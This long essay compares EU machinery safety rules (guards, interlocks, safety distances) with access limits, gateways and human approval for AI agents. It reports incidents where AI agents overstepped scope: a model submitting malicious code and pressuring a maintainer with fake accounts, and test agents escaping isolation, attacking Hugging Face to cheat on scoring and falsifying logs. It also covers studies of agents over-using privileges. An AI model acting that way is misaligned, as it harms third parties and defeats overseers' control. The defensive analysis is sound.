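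Doshi and colleagues apply an adapted version to a calendar agent that resolves scheduling conflicts and can list events, change them and send email. They identify what each affected person values, define losses based on those values, and look for agent behaviour that could cause them. In their example, a user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease at the time of a work meeting, and the agent mentions the appointment when it emails colleagues to move the meeting. The disclosure involves no malfunction or attack. From such cases they derive requirements precise enough for a program to enforce, for instance that no email may contain details private to people other than its recipient.

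The widest analysis, *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026), covers both a coding agent and the organisation around it, a generic AI company reconstructed from public documents. Using STPA, Carlucci and colleagues find that an order to stop the agent may come too late because the warning waits in a queue or the company's approval procedure is slow. Using a related method, which looks for trouble in the normal variation of work, they find that reviewers may read the agent's explanation before its code and then check the code against the explanation. Pressure to work faster may also cause permission exceptions to accumulate while alert rules and review grow laxer. These paths to harm are plausible, but the researchers had no operating data to confirm that any of them occurs, so they decline to rank the hazards by severity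 or likelihood.

They also set aside failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), a part-by-part review of how a system could fail and with what result. They argue that it misses harm from interactions between parts that all work. *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (2026), a study of 385 faults from 40 software repositories, gives this some support because it found that failures rarely stayed within one component. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) still uses FMEA, but adds failures of planning and action for agents and of communication for groups of agents, and links each to causes, warning signs and controls.

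*Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (Boston, Hanson and colleagues, 2026) uses severity grades adapted from FMEA to sort problems after an auditing agent has run, not to predict them. Most of the researchers work for the company Reins AI. Over 220 runs on synthetic documents, their rules sent 243 serious findings to people and about 10,200 minor ones to automatic tracking. The researchers had also planted known errors in the documents, which makes this one of the few studies to test its coverage against known answers. The monitors could not distinguish documents with planted errors from clean ones, because defects in how the system's stages fitted together hid the difference.

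The completeness of a hazard list depends mainly on working through the method in order. Doshi and colleagues used a program that searches every sequence of steps up to a fixed length for a violation, and it found none once their rules were in force. That is strong evidence about the hazards they had listed, within a simplified model, but the program cannot search for a loss that nobody listed. Carlucci and colleagues call their results "exploratory rather than exhaustive" and expect that other analysts would plausibly identify different hazards. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, offer prompts to help analysts find causes, and try them on an agent that monitors chats for an intelligence agency. The prompts cover only a simple arrangement of controller and controlled process, and leave out systems with several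 agents and systems that modify their own training.

Using a language model to find more hazards also introduces problems. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to an AI tool that performs hazard analysis. The hazards it identifies include a tampered system description that steers the analysis and a report issued with unresolved validation errors.

Machine builders cannot prove that a hazard list is complete either, but they can compare it with the examples in ISO 12100 and with standards for particular kinds of machine. Kumar and colleagues show how incident records could begin to serve this purpose for agents. They compared their registry with InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 test cases, and found that every InjecAgent case involved an attacker. The set therefore left out failures without one, such as the deletion of the Replit database.

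### Does a general-purpose agent have limits to assess?

Every step after the first depends on the limits. A language-model agent can write code, negotiate by email or reorganise a database, and its developer may not know which of these a customer wants. If the agent has no fixed intended use, an assessor cannot list its tasks or identify misuse, which is a departure from intended use. Doshi and colleagues accept much of this argument. They consider general-purpose agents difficult to secure because their wide scope makes precise safety requirements hard to state.

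Industrial robots suggest a reply, because they are general-purpose too. The same arm can load a press, weld car bodies or stack boxes. Its maker usually sells it without an application, as partly completed machinery, but must still carry out a risk assessment. The essential requirements apply to the arm where they are relevant, except those that can only be met once the arm is part of a machine. The maker can ensure that the joints hold still when the power fails, but it can't know whether the gripper will carry cushions or knives. The integrator, the firm that builds the robot cell, knows this and assesses the risks of the application.

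This division leaves some cases unclear. The Commission's 2021 proposal reported concerns about the boundary between partly completed and complete machinery. The principle still works well, because someone always has to choose an application before the arm does anything useful.

The division of risk assessment between a robot arm's maker and its integrator carries over to narrow deployments of agents. The model's developer corresponds to the arm's maker, and the shop using the agent, or a contractor who sets it up, corresponds to the integrator. The developer can test how readily the model follows hidden instructions, but only the integrator knows that one of the databases holds customers' addresses and that the backup runs at three in the morning. Under the draft of ISO 12100, the assessment may likewise fall to a manufacturer, integrator, supplier or user, since its term "designer" covers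 all four. The calendar agent shows that a narrow task and three tools can be enough to produce usable requirements, even though the underlying model could do far more.

The reply fails when the agent remains general-purpose in operation. The arm is sold as versatile, but once installed in a cell it repeats one job and cannot fit itself with a different gripper. If the shop tells its agent to "bring down our hosting costs", the agent decides what that involves. It may write a script, install a package, move data to a cheaper provider or hand part of the work to another agent. No integrator has assessed that application, because the agent put it together during the task. Robots that take open-ended orders pose the same difficulty. *ARGOS* (2026) argues that hazard analysis based on a fixed list of functions fails for robots that act on users' instructions.

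The shop could instead set limits by access, and consider the worst the agent could do with its accounts, whatever the task. This is a sensible fallback, and it gives an upper bound on severity as long as the access stays fixed. But it gives little information about likelihood, and combinations of tools are easy to miss. Doshi and colleagues cite a case on the code-hosting site GitHub in which hidden instructions led an agent to read private files and then publish them, using two functions that are unremarkable on their own. An agent with a shell can also extend its access, for example by finding a password in a configuration file. Bouke found that in 20 of 22 reported incidents the environment allowed an effect outside the agent's approved scope. In those cases, a risk assessment based on the approved scope would have covered less than the running system could do.

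## Removing hazards by design

When a risk assessment shows that a risk needs reducing, the European Union requires the maker to apply three kinds of measure "in the order given" (Annex III, section 1.1.2(b)). First, the maker must eliminate hazards or, where that is impossible, minimise risks through the design itself, which engineers call inherently safe design. Second, the maker must add protective measures, such as fences and light curtains, for the risks that design cannot eliminate. Third, the maker must tell users which risks remain, what training they need, and whether they should wear protective equipment.

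Most machines end up with all three, but the order limits what a maker may leave to the later steps. If the robot arm has a sharp corner that serves no purpose, the engineering firm must round it off rather than just put up a sign. Other requirements in Annex III follow the same order. The maker must design moving parts to prevent dangerous contact and add guards "where risks persist", and must reduce noise "in particular at source".

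A rounded corner needs no maintenance, and nobody has to notice or obey anything for it to work. A fence protects people only while its panels are in place, and a light curtain can fail. A warning works only if every reader obeys it every time. The press cell jams about once an hour, so an operator who works 220 eight-hour days a year deals with about 1,760 jams. An operator who obeyed the sign 999 times in 1,000 would still reach into the running press almost twice a year. Changing the feed so that blanks stop jamming removes the reason to reach in.

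### Gaps, speed and force

Designers can remove some hazards through geometry. Two parts that close on each other cannot crush a finger if the opening is too small for it to enter, or if the gap never becomes narrow enough to squeeze it. Under ISO 13857, the standard on safety distances, an opening of up to 4 millimetres may be as close as 2 millimetres to a dangerous part, because so little of a fingertip fits through. ISO 13854, on crushing, instead sets minimum gaps of 25 millimetres for a finger, 100 for a hand and 500 for a whole body. The firm could enclose the press tools and feed each blank through a slot slightly thicker than the steel, and it could leave a wide gap between the arm and the fence posts.

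A designer can also reduce a machine's speed. The energy of a moving arm grows with the square of its speed, so slowing it from 2 metres per second to 250 millimetres per second cuts the energy to one sixty-fourth. ISO 10218, the international standard for industrial robots, limits the arm to 250 millimetres per second in the reduced-speed mode in which a technician teaches it new positions. A slow arm also gives the technician more time to step aside.

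Robots that work beside people without a fence need limits on force and pressure as well. ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification from 2016, set limits for each part of the body, based on tests of when volunteers began to feel pain. For a trapped hand the limit was 140 newtons, roughly the weight of a 14-kilogram load. The limit was twice as high for a brief bump that left the hand free to move. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218-2, which covers complete robot applications, incorporated this material. It treats collaboration as a property of the application rather than the robot, because an arm that is harmless when it carries foam may be dangerous when it carries something sharp.

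The press cell has this problem. The specification's pressure limits for the hand were roughly 200 to 300 newtons per square centimetre, depending on the spot. If the arm pushed the edge of a 2-millimetre blank against one centimetre of skin with the permitted 140 newtons, the force would act on only 0.2 square centimetres. The pressure would be 700 newtons per square centimetre, so a gentler arm alone would not allow the firm to do without the fence.

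A motor too weak to exceed a 140-newton limit stays within it whatever the software does. If the designer uses a stronger motor, the limit holds only while the controller works, so the firm has to treat that limit as a safety function.

### The server agent with less access

In computer security, the nearest equivalent of inherently safe design is least privilege, the principle that a person or program should have only the access its task requires. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) explains that agents often get more because their value lies in flexibility, which tempts developers to give them a broad set of tools and credentials at the start. The paper proposes limiting the tools an agent can see, checking that the current step needs the tool it picked, and restricting the objects it may use the tool on, the amount of data that comes back, and the authority it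 can pass to a helper agent.

The online shop's server agent starts with the main database credentials and a written rule never to delete live customer records. The shop could replace those credentials with an account that cannot delete from the customer tables. If the agent then mistakes the live records for an old copy and tries to delete them, the database rejects the command. The shop must also remove passwords from any configuration files the agent can open. The agent can no longer merge duplicate customer records or complete an update that restructures those tables, so an administrator has to do these jobs, sometimes at night.

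Much of the agent's diagnostic work requires only reading. Read-only access prevents mistaken writes but not leaks, because an agent that can read a row can paste it into a support reply. The shop therefore has to withhold the columns with names and addresses. Without them, the agent cannot tell a particular customer which of their orders an outage has delayed.

Permissions can also be limited in time. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (2026) treats the tools an agent can see as its standing authority, and argues that the agent should get high-risk authority only when the task calls for it and someone has authorised it. The shop could issue the agent a thirty-minute key to one server whenever an alert arrives. A thief would have little time to use a stolen key, and a confused agent could damage only one server. However, the key might expire halfway through an update and leave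 the server unable to start. The shop has to add this new hazard to its risk assessment.

Like the slow robot arm, caps on rate and spending limit the damage and give people time to react. Suppose the mail server accepts only twenty messages an hour from the agent. If someone notices a fraudulent payment request after three hours, at most sixty customers have received it. Under the same cap, a genuine outage notice would take more than ten days to reach 5,000 customers, unless the shop exempts a fixed text that staff have written in advance. A daily limit on renting extra servers could also leave the shop short of capacity during a sale.

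The shop can make some operations reversible, for instance by replacing the delete command with one that moves files to a holding area for thirty days. This makes mistakes less severe but no less frequent. The held files still take up space, so if the agent's job includes clearing full disks, the holding area has to be on a different disk. Email cannot be made reversible in this way, because the shop cannot recall a message once a customer has read it.

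The agent can test an update on a copy of the shop's system filled with invented customers instead of on the live one, which removes the deletion and leak hazards from that part of its work. Someone has to keep the copy up to date, and tests on it will miss faults that appear only under real traffic. If the shop fills the copy with real customer data to save effort, the data can leak from there too.

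After these changes, the agent can still restart services, install updates on live servers and send a limited amount of mail, and these remaining risks need guards.

Nearly all of these measures are settings, so they are easier to undo than a 4-millimetre slot in steel. When something urgent fails, an administrator can give the agent back the main database password in a minute. The database's permission check is also a program and may have faults of its own. Least privilege therefore needs some of the upkeep that machine builders avoid by designing a hazard out. The shop has to review permissions regularly, or exceptions will accumulate until the agent has its old access back.

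### What restriction costs

*Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) measured how much performance agents lose under such restrictions. Twelve coding agents each attempted 89 command-line tasks three times at each of three levels of restriction. The open level gave agents full administrator rights, unlimited network access and a writable file system. The middle level removed only the administrator rights. The strictest level also limited network traffic to approved domains and made most of the file system read-only. The operating system enforced the limits, and the agents learned of them only through error messages.

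At the strictest level, every agent's success rate fell, by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points, and its spending per task rose, by 16% to 167%. Grok 4.5 had the smallest drop in success rate but the largest increase in cost. Seven tasks became impossible. On the other 82, the average success rate fell from 72.5% to 66.9% when the agents lost administrator rights, and to 65.1% under the full restrictions.

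The agents seldom gave up, and most of the additional failures were runs that reached the time limit or ended in a wrong solution. The researchers also read 200 restricted runs of one agent on two tasks, where the median cost had roughly tripled. Nearly all of the increase came from workarounds, such as building a blocked tool from its source code. On a live server, such workarounds could also create hazards that nobody has assessed.

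Success fell from 70.3% to 54.5% on the 32 tasks whose published solution no longer worked under the restrictions, and hardly changed on the 50 tasks whose solution still worked. Before restricting anything, the shop can run its existing maintenance scripts under the new account to see which ones fail. The agent might also fail less often than the study suggests if the shop tells it in advance what is off limits. The study did not test how much security the restrictions provide. Accomplish AI, the researchers' company, funded it.

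Other experiments suggest that agents often use more access than they need. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) describes tests in 544 simulated scenarios, each with three limited tools and three more powerful ones. Any of the six could complete the task, but the limited tools sometimes returned a temporary error. The paper reports how often a model used a powerful tool before trying all the limited ones. Six of eleven models did so in more than 30% of scenarios. The rate was 64.9% for Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and below 10% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5.

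Errors made the models much more likely to switch to a powerful tool. GPT-5.2 chose one immediately in 5 scenarios, and after trying two limited tools in 35. This matters for the server agent, which does much of its work when something is already broken. Infrastructure tasks, the category closest to its job, had some of the highest rates. Training models to refuse harmful requests did not reliably lower the rate, which fell from 68.8% to 62.5% in one small model but rose from 50.4% to 60.7% in another.

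### Where written instructions belong

The easiest response is to tell the agent to use the least powerful tool that will do the job. Such an instruction resembles a warning, the weakest of the three steps, because it works only if its reader follows it. The comparison is imperfect because the sign on the press is there to inform the operator, whereas a prompt, the written instructions a model receives, is part of what controls the agent. In that respect a prompt is closer to the arm's motion program. But a motion program that stops the arm at a given point does so every time unless something breaks, while the effect of a prompt depends on the model, the wording and the situation.

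In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) reran the 544 scenarios on eight models, with and without a least-privilege instruction. The instruction reduced the share of scenarios in which GPT-5.2 used a powerful tool at any point from 16.0% to 4.8%. For Qwen3.5-397B, the share fell from 77.2% to 53.5%, and to 39.3% when each tool also carried a label showing its privilege. Qwen3-8B tried more of the limited tools first but used a powerful one about as often as before. The researchers conclude that visible privilege labels complement enforcement but cannot replace it.

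The results in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) are more favourable to written rules. The study gave three widely used coding agents 128 maintenance tasks, such as restarting services and deleting old files. The agents proposed 143 actions outside the permitted scope, but 132 of these broke rules that appeared neither in the request nor in the output of the agent's tools. In one case, a user asked an agent to delete old files without saying whose, and the agent selected another user's. When each request was changed to state the permitted environment, owner and component or branches, the agents proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 reruns.

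Many apparent cases of disobedience may therefore come from gaps in the request, and a shop that writes no rules is taking an unnecessary risk. However, the researchers derived the missing rules from the benchmark's answer key, whereas the shop has to think of them itself. The reruns also contained no hidden instructions from outsiders. A rule that names the environment, the owner and the component is often precise enough to set as a permission in software. *SudoBench* (2026), a benchmark of how agents handle authorisation, supports using software to enforce the refusals that a program can check and model training to reduce failures on authorised requests.

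A serious incident in July 2026 is much less encouraging. During cybersecurity tests at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), AI models took unsanctioned actions against real people. In the worst case, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI says no real-world harm resulted. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs. AISI had deliberately enabled internet access, and Anthropic's safeguards for general-release models were off.

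In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, AISI (2026) examined how far the incident came from failures of alignment, meaning a model's failure to reliably act as intended and respect the limits it has been given. Researchers replayed the evaluation in simulation, analysed the model's reasoning and asked it about the scope of the test. In the accompanying technical report, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that the model often concluded, with invalid justifications, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies.

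The agents in the maintenance tasks mostly stayed in scope once they were given the rule they had lacked. Mythos 5 could often state that an attack would harm real people but attacked anyway, much as a press operator who knows the danger may still reach in. A hacking exercise rewards a model for getting past obstacles, so this result does not show how often a maintenance agent would ignore a plain prohibition. Järviniemi and colleagues still recommend that evaluators treat such behaviour as important evidence of alignment failure, even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

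The institute concludes, as a machine builder might, that test environments must prevent harm by models "regardless of whether they behave as expected". Anthropic reports that the institute's cyber tests no longer include internet access by default. Without a connection, a model cannot reach a stranger's software project, however it assesses the stranger.

A prompt therefore belongs in the last of the three steps, even though it addresses the agent rather than a person. The shop should write a good prompt, because it may supply a rule that the agent cannot infer, but should not keep a dangerous permission just because the prompt forbids its use. The shop's administrators also need an equivalent of the machine's manual that lists what the agent could still do wrong with its access.

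### Access as both the hazard and the use

One objection to this approach is that the same access makes an agent both dangerous and useful. A press that can crush a hand can still do its job behind a fence, but an agent that cannot change anything on a server cannot maintain the server. On this view, every hazard the shop removes also prevents the agent from doing some of its work.

The same is true of a saw blade, because the teeth that cut wood can also cut fingers. Annex III accounts for this by forbidding sharp edges on accessible parts only "insofar as their purpose allows". But where an operator has to work close to a moving part, the maker must put fixed or interlocked guards over the sections that do no cutting and use adjustable guards to restrict access to the section that does. The maker therefore has to work out how much exposed blade the cut requires.

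The measurements suggest that agents have a good deal of hazardous access they don't need. Of the 89 tasks that Davidovich and colleagues used, 82 could still be solved under the strictest restrictions, although finding a solution took more resources. The models that Yang, Bu and colleagues tested often used powerful tools where a limited one would have been enough. The shop's agent, for example, needs permission to delete log files but not customer records.

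Some access is harder to divide. Installing system updates on a server usually takes administrator rights, which let an agent do almost anything to that server. The shop can restrict the agent to one server at a time or to approved packages, but it cannot remove the hazard without also taking the task away from the agent.

The comparison with the saw also holds only if someone knows in advance where the cut will be. With an open-ended instruction, such as reducing hosting costs, no one knows in advance which access the agent will need. The shop must then either grant broad access at the start, or grant little and have someone judge each request for more.

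## Guards, interlocks and their software counterparts

After the engineering firm has designed out the hazards it can, the press can still crush a hand, and the arm still swings through the space in front of it. Annex III requires guards or protective devices for these remaining risks. Sections 1.3.8 and 1.4 set out which kinds suit which moving parts and how each kind must work.

### The devices in Annex III

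The simplest device is a fixed guard, such as the fence around the cell, which people can open or remove only with tools. Its bolts must stay attached to the panel or the machine when someone removes the panel. Where possible, the panel must also not stay in place without its bolts, so that nobody mistakes a loose panel for a working guard.

An operator who has to get in every hour will not unbolt a fence each time, so the firm adds a gate, which is an interlocking movable guard. Its interlock, often a switch on the gate frame, must prevent the arm and the press from starting until the gate is closed, and must give a stop command whenever the gate opens. If someone could reach a dangerous part before it stops, the gate also needs guard locking, a bolt that keeps it shut until the danger has passed.

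For belts, gears and other parts that only transmit motion, the maker must use one of these two guards, and must choose the interlocking one if people will need frequent access. For parts that do the work, such as the press tools, the maker can also use protective devices or a combination. An adjustable guard, such as the one on the saw, must be easy to adjust without tools, and its protection depends on someone setting it correctly for each job.

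A protective device such as a light curtain does not physically block anyone, so the control system must ensure that the machine's moving parts cannot start while a person is within reach, and that nobody can reach them while they are moving. A two-hand control does this for a press by running it only while the operator holds down two buttons, one with each hand.

If any component of an interlocking guard or protective device is missing or fails, the machine must stop or be unable to start. Engineers usually achieve this by making the machine depend on a continuous signal. While a gate is closed, current flows through its switch to a safety controller. Opening the gate interrupts the current, and so does a cut wire, a loose plug or a missing switch. A short circuit could keep the current flowing with the gate open, so designers often use two circuits and program the controller to stop the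 machine if their signals differ. Protective devices must also stay fully effective or give a stop command if the power or network connection fails.

Stopping can also create a hazard. If the gripper needed power to hold a blank, a power cut would make it drop the blank, which Annex III also forbids. The firm can avoid this by using a gripper that springs hold shut. The rule on missing parts does not cover fixed guards. A fence sends no signal to the press, so the press keeps running if someone removes a panel.

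### From the gate switch to standstill

Suppose the operator sees a jam and pulls the gate open while the arm is moving at full speed. The switch takes 20 milliseconds to register the opening, the safety controller takes 30 to process it, and the motor drives take another 50 to respond. With the heaviest permitted blank in its gripper, the arm then needs 400 milliseconds to brake. It stops half a second after the gate opened, during which the operator has been walking towards it.

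ISO 13855, the standard on where to put safeguards, turns this half second into a distance. The current edition dates from November 2024 and replaced the one from 2010. Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards*, a guide from a manufacturer of safety equipment, gives its formula:

S = (K × T) + DDS + Z

S is the minimum distance between the safeguard and the danger, K is the speed at which a person approaches, and T is the system's overall response time. DDS allows for the distance someone can reach past the safeguard before it reacts, and Z covers any supplements. K is 2,000 millimetres per second for a reaching hand or arm and 1,600 for a walking person. If the higher speed gives a distance of more than 500 millimetres, the designer may recalculate with the lower speed, but the distance must still be at least 500. No distance may be less than 100 millimetres.

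If the gate needs no allowance for reach or supplements, the higher speed gives 2,000 × 0.5 = 1,000 millimetres. This is more than 500, so the firm may use the lower speed and place the gate at least 1,600 × 0.5 = 800 millimetres from the nearest point the arm can reach. The light curtain at the stack of blanks has to be further away, because fingers can pass between its beams before it detects them. For a curtain that detects objects 30 millimetres thick, the 2010 edition added 128 millimetres, which makes the distance 928 millimetres for the same stopping time.

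If the press has a heavy flywheel and needs two seconds to stop, the gate would have to be 3.2 metres away, and the factory may not have the space. With guard locking, the operator presses a button to request entry. The controller stops the arm and the press, waits until sensors confirm that both are at a standstill, and then releases the bolt, so the operator's walking speed no longer matters. However, a locked gate can trap someone inside, so the cell needs a way to prevent this or at least a way to call for help. The cell should not restart automatically when the operator leaves and closes the gate. The firm puts the restart button outside the fence, where the operator can see that nobody is still inside.

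The calculation depends on an accurate stopping time. A firm that measures it should use the highest of ten measurements, according to a page about the standard from Drives and Controls, a Canadian supplier. If the brakes wear and the arm's total stopping time rises to 600 milliseconds, the gate should be 960 millimetres away, so the place where the firm originally put it is now too close.

### Guards around the server agent

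The online shop can build a rough counterpart to each of these devices.

| On the press cell | Around the server agent | If it fails or nobody answers |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed fence | Isolated environment in which the agent's commands run | The agent does not start; a hidden gap gives no signal |
| Adjustable guard | Network allow-list, a list of the only addresses the agent may contact | Without a valid list, all connections are blocked |
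| Interlocked gate | Gateway, a program outside the model that checks every tool call | Without a reply, the call does not run |
| Guard locking | Human approval before an irreversible action | The request expires and counts as refused |
| Two-hand control | Release by two people | One approval has no effect and expires |

An isolated environment is usually a container or a virtual machine, which behaves like a separate computer. Like the fence, it has no switch that trips when part of it is missing. The shop therefore has to look for gaps, for example with a daily test that tries to contact a forbidden address and shuts the agent down if the connection succeeds.

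The allow-list resembles an adjustable guard because it exposes only what the current work requires and needs frequent adjustment. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes isolation as safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability. Unlike a saw operator, who may adjust the guard without tools, the agent must not be able to edit its own list.

The gateway fails safely if it alone holds the credentials, such as the database password. If it crashes, the agent loses access, just as a cut wire stops the arm. If the agent has the password and is only supposed to get the gateway's approval first, a faulty agent can bypass that step. The shop could let commands through during a gateway outage to keep its servers running, but that would be like fitting a gate switch that lets the press run when its cable breaks.

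A gateway crash, like an expired key, can leave an update half finished. The gateway should therefore approve the whole update before the first step, and the shop should prepare a way to restore the old version. These precautions are the software equivalent of the spring-loaded gripper.

The safety distance also has a software counterpart. On the cell, K × T is how far a person gets before the arm stops. For the agent, the damage done before a monitor cuts it off is the rate at which it can do harm multiplied by the time the monitor needs. If the agent can copy 10,000 customer records a second and the monitor needs three seconds, the agent copies 30,000 records. A limit of 100 records a second reduces that to 300. No monitor is fast enough to stop a command that deletes the whole table at once, so such a command has to be checked before it runs.

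If nobody answers a request for human approval, the gateway must treat the silence as a refusal, even if a disk fills up over the weekend as a result. Requiring two people to approve an action can keep one careless click from releasing it, provided the second person does not simply trust the first. This differs from a two-hand control, which requires both of the operator's hands to keep them out of the press. Approvals should not go through the company's email, because the agent has an account there and might be able to answer its own request.

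### How often people defeat machine guards

Annex III requires guards that are not easy to bypass, but people bypass them anyway. The German accident insurers first measured this between 2003 and 2005. *Bypassing of protective devices on machinery* (Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues, 2006) describes the study, which questioned about 1,000 safety experts and examined about 200 machines. According to the results announced by DGUV, the insurers' umbrella organisation, at least 37% of stationary industrial machines had permanently or temporarily defeated safeguards. Most of these machines were recently built and carried the CE marking. Some suppliers explained how to defeat the safeguards and provided the tools.

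A newer survey, DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards*, gives a lower figure. Its 839 respondents, most of them safety professionals, answered between 2020 and 2022. On average, they estimated that safeguards were defeated on 27.2% of machines, permanently on 10% and only for certain tasks on about 17%. More than half believed that the practice had declined over ten years. The two surveys are not strictly comparable, and both rely heavily on estimates. The newer one recruited at trade fairs and through social media, so people interested in the subject may be overrepresented.

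People defeat guards mainly when a guard blocks a task they have to finish. Of the respondents, 45.4% reported that people defeated movable guards frequently or permanently, compared with 32.1% for fixed guards and 14.9% for protective devices such as light curtains, which get in the way less. Respondents most often named troubleshooting and fault clearance as the occasion (63.3%), followed by setting up and repair.

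Half of the respondents knew of a case in which a superior was aware that a safeguard had been defeated. Where managers tolerated defeated safeguards, 36.8% of respondents reported an accident caused by one, compared with 17.9% elsewhere. DGUV's *Manipulation von Schutzeinrichtungen* (2021) reports that experts estimate a good quarter of all workplace accidents on machines result from defeated safeguards. It also reports that most people who work on such a machine know about the defeated safeguard, but few feel at greater risk.

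ISO 14119, the standard on interlocking devices, first addresses the reasons people defeat them. If a technician has to watch the arm move while adjusting it, the maker should provide a mode for that. Annex III allows such a mode with the guard open, but normally only if it disables all other modes, the machine moves only while the technician holds down a control, the risk is reduced, and nothing can trigger a movement through the sensors. The standard then covers ways to make defeat harder. The maker can mount the switch out of reach or behind a cover, fasten it with screws that ordinary tools cannot undo, or use a coded switch that responds only to its counterpart on the gate, and not to a spare magnet or a piece of metal. The controller can also check whether the signals are plausible. If the cell has run for a whole shift, including jams, and the controller has not registered the gate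 opening, someone has probably taped a spare actuator to the switch.

### Approving without reading

Defeating an interlock takes some effort. People can defeat an approval step simply by clicking "approve".

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of its permission requests. Most requests are harmless, so this does not prove carelessness. For a better test, the company had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers were not working on their own projects and had less to lose than the shop's administrators. Anthropic also used the results to justify replacing most requests with an automated check,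 which blocked 89% of the same commands.

Other research suggests the problem is real, even if Anthropic's test exaggerates it. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a survey of 107 software practitioners, 47.7% believed they read permission requests carefully. A third said they skimmed them, a fifth approved by default, and a third had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". But 76.6% of those surveyed said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges.

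Reading approval requests carefully does not always help either. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports about agents and files and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had switched on automatic approval. In 31, the request showed a command but not what it would do to the files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine whatever the script contains.

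Some users remove the guard altogether. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks. These users may still be watching the agent. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Dhanorkar et al., 2026) cites usage data in which experienced users turned on automatic approval more often but also interrupted the agent more often.

If Anthropic's automated check blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, and the agent cannot make progress, the program goes back to asking the user. This formally meets the machine builder's rule for a safe failure, because nothing runs until someone answers. But in Anthropic's own test, people answering these requests stopped far fewer dangerous commands than the automated check did.

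In the German survey, people defeated safeguards much less often when the safeguards hindered them least, which suggests that the shop should ask for approval rarely and only for actions it cannot undo. People seem to pay more attention to such decisions. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of individual requests, although many may reject a plan because they want something else rather than because it is dangerous. The request should also describe the action's effect. "Delete 41,000 customer records, last changed four minutes ago" is harder to approve without thinking than a line of code. Annex III similarly requires that the information a machine's operator needs not be so excessive that it overloads them. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves, and much of what the shop's agent does falls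 into that category.

### When agents look for a way out

An agent may look for openings in its guard, which a press does not do. On the press cell, the people who defeat guards are outside the fence. The guards must, where possible, contain any blank that flies off, but a blank travels in a straight line at a speed the firm can calculate.

In July 2026, software guards failed while OpenAI was using a set of tasks called ExploitGym to test how well its models could exploit software flaws. The agents were meant to be isolated from the internet and from one another, and OpenAI had deliberately turned off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity. METR, which evaluates AI models, investigated the incident with a researcher from Redwood Research. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents communicated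 through an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, mainly to learn how the test was scored so that they could cheat. They recognised that the attack was out of scope.

The agents needed to install software, so OpenAI deliberately left an opening in their isolation by giving them access to an internal service that supplied software packages. According to METR, this service was not explicitly designed to keep its users separate. The agents first used it to leave each other notes, which did not require breaking in, and later found previously unknown flaws that let them reach the internet. The service was like the slot for feeding blanks into the press cell, except that nobody had calculated what could pass through the service.

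OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) describes several early warnings. An internal team noticed the message board and forbidden internet access around 26 May. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm, but the staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July, after an outage, responders discovered that agents had gained administrator control of the package service. They took it offline and fixed what they had found, and the cyber tests resumed on 7 July. The next day, agents were on the internet again by another route. They broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI stopped the tests only after a further alarm on 19 July. On 20 July, four days after Hugging Face had made the attack public, OpenAI connected it with the tests.

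Stronger isolation would have helped, and so would the rule about failed components. On the press cell, the arm stops automatically when the gate is no longer closed, whereas at OpenAI a known breach of the isolation led to an investigation while the agents kept running.

Afterwards, OpenAI removed the package service from this environment, shut down the models involved and began to rebuild its defences. It now allows outbound connections only to a tightly controlled set of destinations. High-risk code must run in virtual machines behind two separate layers of network isolation, and other controls are meant to stop it from changing its own network boundaries. The company also tested an automatic reviewer that it already offers to customers, which uses a second model to examine tool calls that need higher permissions. OpenAI reported that, in preliminary experiments, the reviewer would have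 flagged most of the dangerous actions. METR's investigation did not cover safeguards.

Agents also targeted the records. METR found at least 96 transcripts in which agents had made the record show one command while another ran, all of them apparently small tests. METR had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents and may have missed subtler cases. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately see. The two accounts are hard to reconcile fully, but either way the gateway and its log should be on a machine the agent cannot reach.

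### Malicious third parties and hostile components

Machinery law arguably deals with attackers already, since control systems must withstand foreseeable malicious attempts by third parties where the risks call for it. The machine must also collect evidence of any intervention in its software, legitimate or not. Other requirements apply even without an attacker. A fault in the control system's logic must not lead to a hazardous situation, and a self-evolving machine must stay within its defined task and movement space. Because these requirements demand a result whatever the cause, an assessor could read them together as covering a control program that works against its own safeguards.

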